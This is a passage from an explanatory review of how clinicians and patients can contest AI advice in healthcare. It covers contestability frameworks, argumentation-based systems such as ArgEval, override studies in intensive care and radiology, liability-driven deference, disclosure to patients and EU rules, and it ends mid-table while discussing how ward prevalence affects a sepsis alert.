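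Legally, this doesn't cover most ward systems, because Article 22 protections concern fully automated decisions, and in the sepsis case a doctor decides. Alfrink and colleagues argue that the line between automated and human decisions is blurred in practice, because a human reviewer is a poor safeguard if he lacks the authority to change the decision or has no information beyond what the system gave him. A doctor who prescribed antibiotics to every flagged patient without examining anyone would have left the decision to the software. But the junior doctor did examine this patient, so the patient would probably have no Article 22 claim.

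*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) finds that the GDPR and the EU's AI Act both give patients grounds to ask for an explanation, but that neither specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

The ethical part of Ploug and Holm's argument doesn't depend on Article 22. They argue that patients' interests in privacy, freedom from discrimination and protection from harm justify a right to contest four aspects of an AI diagnosis: its use of data, its possible bias, its performance, and the division of labour between the AI and health professionals. They then derive thirteen items of information that a person would need to do so. The table applies these items to the sepsis alert, with further invented details where needed.

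| Dimension | What the patient can ask | Answer for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. What types of data did the system use? | Age, operation, vital signs and blood results |
| Data | 2. Where did the data come from? | Her hospital record, including the four o'clock observations |
| Bias | 3. What data did developers train it on? | Records of earlier patients, mostly from medical wards |
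| Bias | 4. Who labelled the training data? | Hospital coders, using discharge diagnoses |
| Bias | 5. Has anyone tested it for bias? | Yes, by age and sex, but not by type of ward |
| Performance | 6. How well does it perform? | About 22 in 100 patients with this score developed sepsis in testing |
| Performance | 7. How did anyone establish that? | With records from two other hospitals |
| Performance | 8. Which inputs mattered most? | Heart rate and white cell count |
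| Performance | 9. What are the alternatives, and how likely are they? | No sepsis, 78% |
| Performance | 10. What would lead to a new decision? | New vital signs or blood results |
| Division of labour | 11. What did the AI do? | It calculated the score and triggered the alert |
| Division of labour | 12. What did people do? | The nurse and the junior doctor assessed her, and the doctor decides |
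| Division of labour | 13. Who is responsible? | The treating doctor |

The strongest objection, from items 3 and 5, is that the model was trained mostly on medical patients and nobody has checked how it performs on a surgical ward. The doctor couldn't have learned this from any list of the values that raised the patient's score. He had already worked out item 8, which is what most explanation methods provide.

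Ploug and Holm don't expect doctors to explain all this at the bedside, because they think most patients will not want to contest anything. In their view, the doctor must always disclose having received and used AI advice. Developers and hospitals must supply the rest on request, and hospitals must train staff to help patients understand it. A later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2021), raises the number of items to fourteen and sets conditions on the right itself. One condition is that the right must be proportional to the burden it places on others. This matters on a ward, where disputing an alert takes time away from other patients.

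### Objections to Ploug and Holm's account

One objection to Ploug and Holm's account is that it holds AI to a double standard, since nobody asks a consultant for thirteen items of information about how she reached a diagnosis. They answer that patients should be able to contest human diagnoses too, because doctors can also be biased or mistaken and nobody can fully reconstruct their reasoning. The requirements for doctors and AI can't be identical, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data.

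This answers the objection in principle, but they leave others to write the list for human diagnosticians. Until a hospital adopts such a list, the software faces stricter demands than the consultant. That may still be reasonable, because the hospital applies one model to thousands of patients, and a patient can question the consultant directly.

The other objection is that demanding explanations would reduce accuracy, because the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain. Ploug and Holm agree that this would follow if explainability meant "simulatability", a person's ability to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Deep neural networks would fail that test. Contestability requires much less, mainly facts about how developers built and tested the system, plus the key inputs behind the diagnosis. Gathering these facts and training staff costs money, but Ploug and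 Holm conclude that contestability doesn't reduce the performance of any type of AI.

That seems right for most of the list, but too strong for items 8 and 9. The key inputs to a complex model are usually identified using an approximation of the model, which may not be faithful to it. If a model predicts only sepsis, the only alternative it can offer is "no sepsis, 78%". The doctor's alternative is a normal recovery from surgery, which the model does not predict. To answer item 9, the hospital might need a different model, which could be more or less accurate than this one.

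In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) observe that most AI systems are not contrastive, meaning that they don't explicitly compare possible outcomes, whereas a doctor makes a diagnosis by asking which condition best explains the findings. It may therefore be hard to get an answer to "why X and not Y?" when the advice came from an AI.

The 2025 paper mainly argues that an explanation is useful only if it removes the particular puzzlement of the person who asked. This idea comes from the philosopher John Passmore, who noted that an adult who asks why Jones died learns nothing from being told that all men are mortal. A patient may ask about a diagnosis because she wants to know how certain it is, or why it isn't the condition she expected. Or she may suspect that something has gone wrong and want to be able to contest the diagnosis, and perhaps get a second opinion.

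Ploug and Holm think that the output of an explanation method will rarely make much difference to the suspicious patient. She may want to know who developed the system and whether they had a conflict of interest. She may also spot a mismatch with her history, such as the system relying on a test she never had. The woman on the ward could raise this objection if she learned that the model uses lactate, which nobody has measured in her case.

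Ploug and Holm overstate one part of their case when they claim that most explanation methods describe how a system works in general and not why it gave a particular output. They cite LIME, a common form of feature attribution, as an example, but LIME is designed to explain individual predictions, hence the "local" in its full name. Their conclusion still holds, because even an accurate account of why this patient scored 22% would contain nothing about the medical wards in the training data.

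### Contestability by design

In Ploug and Holm's account, a patient can object only after receiving a diagnosis. By then, the developers have already chosen the training records, and a doctor with a good objection to that choice can do little about it quickly. Advocates of contestability by design want systems to be open to challenge throughout their life, including during development.

Alfrink and colleagues used the literature to build a framework of five system features and six development practices. The features are built-in safeguards, interactive control, explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. On the ward, a safeguard could be a second, independent model, with a human reviewing any case where the two disagree. Interactive control would let the doctor correct a value or add that the patient had surgery two days ago, and see how the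 score changes. The explanation should cover why the decision is justified as well as how the system reached it, and the hospital should keep a log of the model's state and inputs at the time of the decision. A reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome. Outsiders need documents on how developers built the system and how well it performs.

Practices that support contesting AI outputs start before a system is ready to use. Developers should assess likely harms in advance and test the system before and after release. Hospitals should train users, and independent bodies should have oversight. The most unusual practice is what the literature calls an agonistic approach, in which developers argue with the people a system will affect about how to represent them in data. If a surgical nurse had been present when developers chose the sepsis model's training records, she might well have asked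 how many of those patients had just had surgery.

The framework also helps show a weakness of challenging single decisions. A probability is very hard to refute with one case, since the 22% could be right even if the woman stays well. Suppose the surgical department reviews the records of 200 patients with scores of about 22% and finds that 12 developed sepsis, when the model predicted 44. Early treatment might explain some of the difference, but the department now has a serious objection that no single doctor could have made. Alfrink and colleagues report that existing appeal procedures tend to handle decisions one at a time, and that researchers want ways for groups to act together.

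Alfrink and colleagues synthesized the framework from other people's proposals and call it preliminary. Most of it concerns automated decisions about people, so the "decision subject" who contests and the "human controller" who responds are usually different people. Doctors using a CDSS partly fill both roles, because they control the treatment but have no more power over the model than their patients do.

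### Computational argumentation

The legal scholar Sarra, whose work Alfrink and colleagues discuss, thinks that contesting requires an exchange of arguments about the particular case, and that a machine can't meaningfully take part in one. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) take nearly the opposite view in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*. They want machines that interact with the people who challenge them and revise their decision-making when a challenge succeeds.

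Computational argumentation represents a decision as a set of arguments that support or attack one another, and calculates which conclusion prevails. Medical researchers have worked with such methods since the mid-1980s, according to *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025). One early system listed arguments for and against the claim that a chemical was carcinogenic, which was useful when there were no statistics.

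The sepsis case can show how an objection changes a conclusion, using invented strengths on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim that the team should treat the patient for sepsis now starts at a neutral 0.5. Two arguments support it: her heart rate suggests infection (0.5), and so does her white cell count (0.4). One argument goes against it: she is walking, drinking and in no more pain than expected (0.4).

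The calculation uses a method called DF-QuAD:

- Arguments on the same side combine so that each adds to the total without pushing it above 1. Strengths *a* and *b* give 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).
- If support exceeds attack by *d*, a claim with starting strength *s* rises to *s* + (1 − *s*)*d*.
- If attack exceeds support by *d*, it falls to *s* − *sd*.

The two supporting arguments combine to 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70. This exceeds the attack by 0.30, so the claim rises to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.65, and the system recommends treatment.

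The doctor now objects that the operation explains the fast heart rate, and the system gives his objection a strength of 0.8. He is attacking a premise, so the strength of the heart-rate argument falls from 0.5 to 0.10 (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8). He then makes the same objection to the white cell count.

| Stage | Heart-rate argument | White-cell argument | Combined support | Attack | Strength of "treat now" |
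|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any objection | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| After the objection on heart rate | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| After both objections | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

One objection weakens the recommendation, and both together reverse it. Anyone can see which premise the objections weakened and by how much. If the surgeon thinks the heart rate is too high to be explained by the operation, she knows which argument to challenge in turn.

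The weak point is the strength of 0.8 assigned to the objections. With these numbers, the conclusion changes only if that strength is above 0.5, so whoever sets it decides the dispute. If the doctor sets it, he can always win, and the method amounts to an override that takes more steps. If a language model sets it, he may need a way to contest the strength of his own objection. The final 0.39 also isn't a probability of sepsis, and nothing in the method ensures that it matches patient outcomes.

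The doctor also could not use this method on the ward's existing alert, because its score comes from a statistical model with no premises to attack. The hospital would need a system that reasons with arguments from the start, or one that treats the 22% as one argument among several.

### Recent systems, and whether clinicians have tested them

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system of the former kind that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes general arguments for and against each of nine treatments, with the conditions under which each argument applies. For a particular patient, the system drops the arguments that don't apply and calculates each treatment's strength from the rest, using a method called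 DF-QuAD.

Most earlier systems of this type offered what Dejl and colleagues call local contestability: a user could contest only the output for one case, so the same mistake could recur with the next patient. ArgEval offers what they call global contestability, because its arguments are shared between patients and a correction to one carries over to every later case where that argument applies.

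ArgEval was tested on 360 short patient descriptions, covering every combination of a few values for age, sex, general condition, tumour location and a genetic marker. An oncologist helped to write and review the rules that determined the right answers. The best version of ArgEval agreed with the rules for 88.2% of treatment recommendations, compared with 86.3% and 87.8% for the language models alone. But some versions did far worse, down to 44.3%, probably because a flaw in a shared argument affects every patient.

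To demonstrate contesting, the researchers chose a middling version of the system and one patient for whom it had ranked surgery and a longer course of radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a suitable drug. They adjusted the strengths of the arguments about radiotherapy. They clarified two definitions because the system had not counted a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as a reason to rule out surgery. Agreement over all 360 descriptions rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

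This is an impressive gain from contesting a single case, but Dejl and colleagues made the corrections themselves and had the right answers. An oncologist would not have those answers, and her mistaken correction would affect later patients just as a good one would. A hospital using such a system would probably want a second person to approve any change to the shared arguments, which would bring back some of the delay of a formal appeal. Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

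Others have only made proposals. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests argumentation as the basis for systems that present competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. For the woman on the ward, the screen might compare a leak with a normal recovery. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes "negotiable recommendations" in medicine, which clinicians could inspect and revise.

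Liedeker and colleagues asked eight physicians from two German epilepsy centres to read ten real cases of patients who had lost consciousness, make their own diagnoses, and then rate three types of argument built from the output of explanation methods. The physicians found the arguments moderately or very easy to understand, and preferred the simplest type, which named two findings that supported the diagnosis. Most would not have used a similar argument to explain the case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the system was or how certain its prediction was, and they disliked seeing the same format for every case. With eight participants, the ratings are only suggestive. The physicians also could not contest the output, since they rated finished arguments and could not change a diagnosis by objecting.

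*CHORAL* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that interprets patient-generated data. Clinicians compared it with a single agent on mental-health cases and rated it higher for helping them find grounds to challenge the system's judgement (5.07 against 4.45). The difference was larger for helping them identify alternative interpretations. Some clinicians used the alternatives to go back to the patient's data and check which interpretation had better support, which is how a good challenge would start. The ratings show how helpful clinicians found the system, but not whether their challenges were right or whether the output changed in response.

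None of this work had clinicians challenge a premise and then measured whether the advice improved. A trial could plant errors in some of the recommendations, as the chatbot trials did, and let physicians argue with the system as well as ignore it. It would have to count how often both mistaken and correct challenges succeeded, because a system that accepted every challenge would score perfectly if only the correct ones counted.

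## Whether clinicians contest AI advice in practice

Most clinical software gives clinicians no way to dispute its advice. A junior doctor who disagrees with a sepsis alert can follow it anyway, ignore it, or act on the part that makes sense to him. Clinicians often act on only part of the advice, at least when it is about treatment.

### Negotiation in intensive care

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive care clinicians, 15 of them senior physicians, decide from real hospital records how to treat four patients with sepsis. All 24 thought aloud as they worked. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a well-known research model that sorts patients into 750 states by their vital signs and test results. For each state, it recommends the dose of fluids and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) that it estimates will save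 the most lives.

Each clinician treated the first patient without AI. For the other three, the screen showed a plain recommendation, then a recommendation with an explanation, then a ranking of five possible treatments. Nobody knows which treatments were right. Because the researchers deliberately picked moments when the model disagreed with what clinicians had most often done for similar patients, the study can show how clinicians handle disagreement, but not how often it arises.

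Clinicians made the recommended choice on both fluids and vasopressors 42% of the time when they saw the AI's advice and 33% of the time when they didn't. Based on these rates, the AI appears to have had little influence, but the transcripts show that it had more.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It changed none of their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They adopted some parts and rejected or delayed others |
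| Consider | 3 | They followed it completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

Even the negotiators made half of their decisions without influence from the AI. In the other half, they often judged each part of the advice separately. Some accepted the fluids but refused the vasopressor. One physician had no real objection to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and see whether the patient responded within a couple of hours. Another was happy to let the AI set the exact amount of fluid once they agreed on the general plan, because that was one less decision to make.

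"Negotiation" overstates what happened, because the clinicians could change their minds but the recommendation stayed the same whatever they said. They did weigh reasons, which takes more thought than reflexively clicking "reject", but in a real unit nobody would have heard their objections.

Some of those objections were worth considering. For one patient, the model recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which a physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The physician had found a real defect in the model. Its developers had divided past doses into equal-sized groups, and because most four-hour periods involved little fluid, nearly all the doses it could recommend were small. A developer could have fixed this for every later patient.

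Other objections were weaker. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the treatment guidelines, and some dismissed advice to start a vasopressor early because the guidelines put fluids first. But some evidence suggests that early vasopressors help, and a model that could only repeat the guidelines would add little to them. Five clinicians judged the advice by whether it matched their own practice, a standard that makes it almost impossible for the AI to correct them.

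Being able to challenge AI also seems to affect how clinicians feel about it. Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*, interviewed seven medical-imaging experts who work on cancer. The experts' trust depended less on whether they accepted AI in general than on their "contestable experiences" with it, and they wanted to supervise both its results and how it reached them. Seven interviews can't establish how strong this link is or whether the experts' challenges improved diagnoses.

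### Overrides in routine use

High override rates are an old problem in clinical software. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. But these rates are a poor guide to how clinicians respond to AI advice, because many hospitals' drug alerts follow simple rules and appear even when the doctor has already considered the problem.

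Radiology offers better data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists at a large US hospital system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the software finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a heat map. The software read about 62,900 scans. For every 1,000 scans, the readings compared as follows.

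| | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Software found a clot | 89 | 17 |
| Software found no clot | 16 | 878 |

Radiologists rejected about 16% of the software's positive findings (17 cases) and about 2% of its negative ones (16 cases). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer that radiologists accept a negative result more readily. But the number of disagreements was almost the same in both directions, and the percentages differ because clots are uncommon, so the software reported far fewer positive findings than negative ones.

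Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have begun agreeing with it by default, which would be automation bias. Hospital pressure to avoid missed diagnoses could also have reduced rejections. The data fit all three explanations, which is a serious limitation because we can't tell whether the increased agreement was justified.

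By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the positive findings, while the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, because the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and roughly one scan in ten triggered an alert. A yearly rejection rate might therefore be based on only six or seven alerts.

Radiologists who rejected the software's findings at similar rates may have done so for different reasons. The software recorded whether they moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts rejected 9% of positive findings. Those who rarely did (8% of alerts) and those who did most often (45%) both rejected about 19%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely looked bypassed the software, while those who looked most often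 examined its evidence and found reasons to disagree. Hovering is a crude measure of attention, but if they are right, a hospital that monitored only override rates could not tell its most careful readers from those who ignored the tool.

The data also do not establish whether the overrides were correct. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected the software's positive finding, both the radiologist and the software found no clot on 65% of the repeat scans, and both found a clot on 31%. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not find, both found no clot on 54% of the repeat scans.

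These percentages imply groups of only about 26 and 48 patients, and they are hard to interpret. Doctors rescan the patients they are worried about, new clots can form within a month, and old ones can dissolve with treatment. Even when the radiologist and the software had both found a clot the first time, both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans, so a clear second scan is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong.

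Counting rejected alerts also leaves out what clinicians do afterwards. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tracked how often visits ended with the software still showing a red alert, in groups with and without the AI. This measure treats a doctor who dismisses a warning and then changes the treatment as having responded to it. If the junior doctor ignored the sepsis alert but ordered a lactate test an hour later, a count of dismissed alerts would record only the dismissal.

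### What deters a challenge

The most detailed account of what it is like to disagree with AI comes from a project funded by the MPS Foundation, which has links to a society that defends doctors against negligence claims. The project's white paper, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), describes mock consultations between 21 UK hospital doctors and actors playing patients. The doctors had to decide whether to advise insulin or a caesarean section. The researchers had written the "AI" output in advance, and in some cases it contradicted clinical guidance or oversimplified the patient's situation.

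Self-doubt was often the first obstacle to contesting the AI's advice. In one scenario, the AI recommended a vaginal birth for a patient whose scar from an earlier operation made that unsafe, and a doctor said the advice had made her second-guess herself "quite a lot". Another doctor still disagreed with the AI but felt guilty for perhaps not knowing better. A third felt some pressure to start a patient on insulin, though they would otherwise have been comfortable continuing with changes to diet and exercise.

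Doctors expect to handle disagreement with AI slightly better than this. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, cited by Lawton and colleagues, 54% said they would be confident ignoring a recommendation they disagreed with. The mock consultations suggest that a doctor can be willing to reject advice and still find doing so unpleasant, particularly in an unfamiliar kind of case.

Disagreement also takes time. One doctor said that in real life they would have stopped to check the guidelines after a surprising recommendation. The junior doctor on the ward can follow the sepsis alert by writing one prescription, but to reject it responsibly he has to examine the patient, explain his view in the notes and come back later. Time pressure did not clearly affect the radiologists, who rejected 18.5% of positive findings on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could easily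 be due to chance. But a radiologist has to look at the scan anyway, so disagreeing adds less work than it does on a ward.

Hierarchy could be another deterrent, though the evidence is thinner. Senior doctors in the UK study thought their experience protected them from bad advice and worried about less experienced doctors. Lawton and colleagues recommend that hospitals should not treat an AI as a senior colleague to whom others defer. The radiologists' years of experience had no clear relationship with whether they rejected the software's findings. However, these radiologists signed the final reports, so the result is weak evidence about trainees and even weaker evidence about nurses. The nurse on the surgical ward would have to contradict the software and then persuade a doctor, who might have to persuade his consultant.

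Written records can also discourage disagreement, as clinicians in the study of medical emergencies feared, and Lawton and colleagues explain why that fear is reasonable. If a doctor rejects a recommendation and the patient comes to harm, a lawyer will ask why. Even a doctor with an excellent answer would probably face a harder question than a colleague who had followed the same recommendation.

### Liability and deference

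Every doctor in the UK study expected to be liable if a patient came to harm after a consultation that involved AI. Lawton and colleagues think the doctors are largely right about current law. They call the clinician a potential "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip. Even if the developer caused the error, the doctor could take most of the blame, because UK product liability law dates from the 1980s and applies poorly to AI. The EU has since reformed its law, but the reform does not apply in the UK, which has left the EU.

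Liability could push doctors to follow AI advice if rejecting it looks worse than accepting it, but not merely because they are liable for every decision. Lawton and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer in which jurors considered it more reasonable for a doctor to accept an AI recommendation than to reject it, even when the recommended treatment was not standard care. A doctor who knows this has a self-interested reason to follow the AI's advice.

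They call the result "algorithmic deference". It differs from automation bias because a doctor can defer to the AI without believing it. Suppose the junior doctor thinks antibiotics would do this patient more harm than good, but prescribes them anyway because "I followed the alert" will be easier to defend than "I examined her and she seemed well" if she turns out to have a leak. Better training in how AI fails would not help him much, since he has already recognised that the advice is poor.

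The white paper makes a good case that this incentive exists, but cannot show how often doctors act on it. Its evidence is mostly what 21 people said after simulations in which no patient could sue them. Findings from juror experiments may also not apply well to the UK, where judges decide medical negligence cases and ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. Other clinicians who reviewed transcripts of the mock consultations agreed with the outcome 73% of the time. Doctors with a sound reason to reject AI advice may therefore have more support from colleagues than they fear.

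Lawton and colleagues want AI tools to give clinicians information without recommending a treatment until lawmakers reform product liability. Most of the doctors preferred this format. They liked having risk figures and disliked getting a "black and white" answer to a question that didn't have one. Doctors would also have no explicit recommendation to reject under this format.

This proposal has two problems. First, in the later sepsis experiment with 228 critical care physicians, a single recommendation led to better treatment choices than a list of options to avoid. The two studies tested different formats, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that clinicians can prefer a format that helps them less. Second, information is hard to separate from advice. The ward's 22% is a risk estimate, but it becomes a recommendation if hospital protocol requires antibiotics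 for every patient above 20%. The white paper itself warns hospitals against linking AI tools to protocols in this way.

### What patients make of the disagreement

A five-member panel of patients and members of the public helped design the scenarios and reacted badly to disagreement between a doctor and an AI. One member trusted clinicians and expected to "lose confidence all round" if a machine contradicted a clinician. Another wondered why the doctor had the tool at all if it gave the wrong information. Disagreeing with the AI can therefore reduce a patient's trust in the doctor, even when the doctor is right.

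Doctors can avoid that drawback by not mentioning the AI, and they usually did not mention it. The actors playing patients reported that their doctor had not told them about it in 41 of 53 consultations. Most did not mind, though a few wondered what else they had not been told. One doctor was determined not to tell a patient that the computer had suggested a vaginal birth, because the suggestion contradicted her clinical judgement and she thought mentioning it would hinder the consultation.

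The white paper recommends letting doctors decide whether to disclose their use of AI advice, except in certain critical situations that hospitals should specify. But Ploug and Holm argue that doctors must always disclose it, because patients can't contest advice they don't know about. Ploug and Holm seem to have the better argument where the doctor and the AI disagree, because that is when the doctor has most reason to keep quiet and the patient has most reason to ask questions.

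Disclosure need not sound alarming. The junior doctor could tell the woman that a computer warning prompted him to examine her, that he thinks the operation explains her fast heart rate, and that he will check again at ten. The UK study did not compare ways of explaining a disagreement, so its results don't show whether this would preserve her confidence. A panel of five and a group of actors also can't represent patients who are ill and frightened.

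### What the rules require

Regulators rely heavily on the clinician's review, but they mostly regulate the software. To qualify for the US exemption described earlier, decision support software must let professionals independently review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption requires the product to make this review possible, but does not oblige a doctor to do it or anyone else to respond if the doctor finds a mistake. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption at all, so the embolism detector needed FDA clearance.

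Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 protects the junior doctor's power to withhold the antibiotics, but it does not give him a right to have the hospital consider his argument that the model was trained on the wrong patients. A hospital could comply while giving him only a "reject" button. Lawton and colleagues make a related criticism of policymakers who think they have dealt with safety and responsibility by saying that a human makes the final decision. The human also needs time, information and some assurance about what will happen if he disagrees.

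### The case against encouraging overrides

Clinicians could make more mistakes if hospitals make it easier to reject AI advice. If an AI is more accurate than a clinician at a yes-or-no question, it is right in most of the cases where they disagree. Unless the clinician can tell which disagreements are the exceptions, most of her overrides will be mistakes, and encouraging her to trust her own judgement will produce more of them.

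A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 800 of 1,000 patients correctly, an AI diagnoses 900 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right about 720 patients and both wrong about 20. They disagree about the other 260, and the AI is right about 180 of those.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
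| Always follows the AI | 900 |
| Rejects 60% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice | 912 |
| Rejects 60% of the wrong advice and 40% of the right advice | 876 |
| Always follows her own judgement | 800 |

To do better than the AI alone, the doctor must be more than 2.25 times (180 ÷ 80) as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. This threshold rises as the AI becomes more accurate relative to her.

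Some evidence suggests that clinicians reject too much good advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays and gave the AI's assessments too little weight. In two other studies, physicians would have done worse if they had ignored the AI. Those in the CORA study corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right one they gave up. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that when nine primary care physicians reviewed AI suggestions, their adherence to evidence-based recommendations rose to 70.0%, and they made very few harmful changes to their plans.

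Whether clinicians can meet the required ratio of 2.25 probably depends on their expertise. In Dratsch's mammogram study, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong and failed to give it 17.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, a ratio of about 2.6. For inexperienced radiologists, the ratio was about 1, so their disagreement with a suggestion was hardly any evidence that it was wrong. The comparison is rough, because mammogram ratings have more than two possible answers and the figure of 2.25 comes from invented accuracies, but it suggests that advice to "trust your own judgement" suits some clinicians much better than others.

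The main reply is that clinicians have information the model lacks. A nurse may have watched the patient walk to the bathroom, for example, but the calculation treats clinicians as less accurate readers of the same data. In the intensive care study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said that a bedside assessment would help them decide. One would have settled a disagreement about fluids by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, and by doing an ultrasound. *Learning from Disagreement*, a paper with a company affiliation, argues on similar grounds that researchers should treat each override as an expert's stated preference for one action over another in a particular patient, rather than as a failure of the system. It says developers could use these preferences to improve the model.

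Some apparent errors may also be sensible decisions. The physicians in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* adopted the AI's suggestions selectively. Doctors have to ration tests and referrals and often spread an investigation over several visits, whereas a language model can easily list every test in the textbook. A study that counts each omitted test as a failure will underestimate the doctor. Experts also disagree about what good care is. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, physicians' assessments of treatment matched one another only 67.1% of the time.

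This reply works for overrides that rest on extra information, but many do not. A doctor who looks at the same heart rate and white cell count and feels less worried has added nothing to the model's data. Extra information can also mislead, as the woman's walk to the bathroom would if she had an early leak. The reply is even weaker in radiology, where the doctor and the software mostly judge the same image, though the doctor may know more about the patient's history.

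Neither side of this argument supports a target for override rates, because the rate depends on both the quality of the advice and how readily staff reject it. Hospitals need a higher proportion of overrides to be correct. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes an experiment on one way to encourage this, in which the software presents arguments for two competing diagnoses and the clinician has to judge between them. Every participant completes five ordinary cases first, so it will be hard to separate the effect of the new format from the effect of practice.

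It would be simpler to ask clinicians who override an alert what they have seen that is not in the record. The nurse could mention the walk to the bathroom, and a colleague could then consider how much that should count against a 22% risk of sepsis. A clinician with nothing to add might reasonably order a test before rejecting the advice.

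## Placing an AI output in context

Contextualisation means relating an AI output to the particular patient, the local population, the medical evidence and the moment in care. Clinicians need all four to act on the sepsis alert, because they cannot decide what to do from a risk of 22% alone. For example, how much weight they should give to the woman's walk to the bathroom depends on how patients with an early leak usually look, how common sepsis is on this ward and what the team can still do tonight.

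| Context | Question about the alert | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | What do people know about her that the record lacks? | She is walking and drinking |
| Population | How common is sepsis among patients like her in this hospital? | Perhaps rarer than on the medical wards that supplied the training data |
| Evidence | What do guidelines and trials support for such a patient? | Prompt treatment of sepsis, but no unnecessary drugs against anaerobic bacteria |
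| Moment | What has the team already done, and what can it still do? | Nobody has measured her lactate, and the surgeon can still examine her tonight |

An explanation is about the model. It can show that a patient's heart rate added 6 percentage points to the score, but a clinician needs context to know that a fast heart rate is common two days after an operation. Researchers still often treat context as part of explanation. *What Clinicians Want* (2019), an early paper on the subject, aimed to turn clinicians' needs into classes of explanation that developers could build.

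Personalisation is also different, because it happens inside the calculation. The 22% is already personalised in that the model calculated it from this patient's own vital signs and blood results. Even a highly personalised score can leave out everything in the table's last column.

Local validation means running a model on a hospital's own past patients and comparing its predictions with what happened to them. It shows how well the model performed on those patients, but someone still has to apply that finding to the patient being treated. A hospital could have an excellent validation report that the staff on a night shift have never seen.

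### Who supplies the context

The clinician is the obvious person to place an AI output in context, since she has seen the patient. In the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians complained that systems had no access to free-text notes, bedside observations, conversations with patients or the patient's insurance details. Some recommended drug doses were impractical given what was available.

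Yet the software sometimes has context that the clinician lacks. Clinicians in the same review valued systems that drew on nursing notes they had no time to read or picked up small day-to-day changes. They also thought the systems could be very helpful on night shifts, when they didn't know the patients.

Clinicians can't easily supply the population context themselves. One nurse sees too few cases of sepsis to estimate how common it is, and clinicians don't seem to ask for this kind of information. During the design work for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, the study of medical emergencies, 19 physicians chose what they would consider when a system advised them about a blood transfusion. Seventeen chose the recommended treatment, 15 chose the patient's probability of needing it, and only three chose information about how well the model performs. The epilepsy specialists who rated computer-generated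 arguments did want such information, so demand for it may depend on how much time clinicians have to decide.

The hospital therefore has to supply population context, for example by choosing an alert threshold that suits its patients and showing how often alerts on each ward are right. Clinicians in several of the reviewed studies wanted thresholds to be adjustable for local patients and ways of working.

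### The same alert on two wards

The local rate of sepsis affects the chance that a sepsis alert is correct more than most people expect. That chance also depends on the alert's sensitivity, which is the percentage of patients with sepsis for whom it goes off, and its specificity, which is the percentage of patients without sepsis for whom it does not go off.

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for 1,000 patients on general wards, where 2% have sepsis, and for 1,000 patients in a high-risk unit, where 20% do.

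| | General wards (2%) | High-risk unit (20%) |
|---|---|---|
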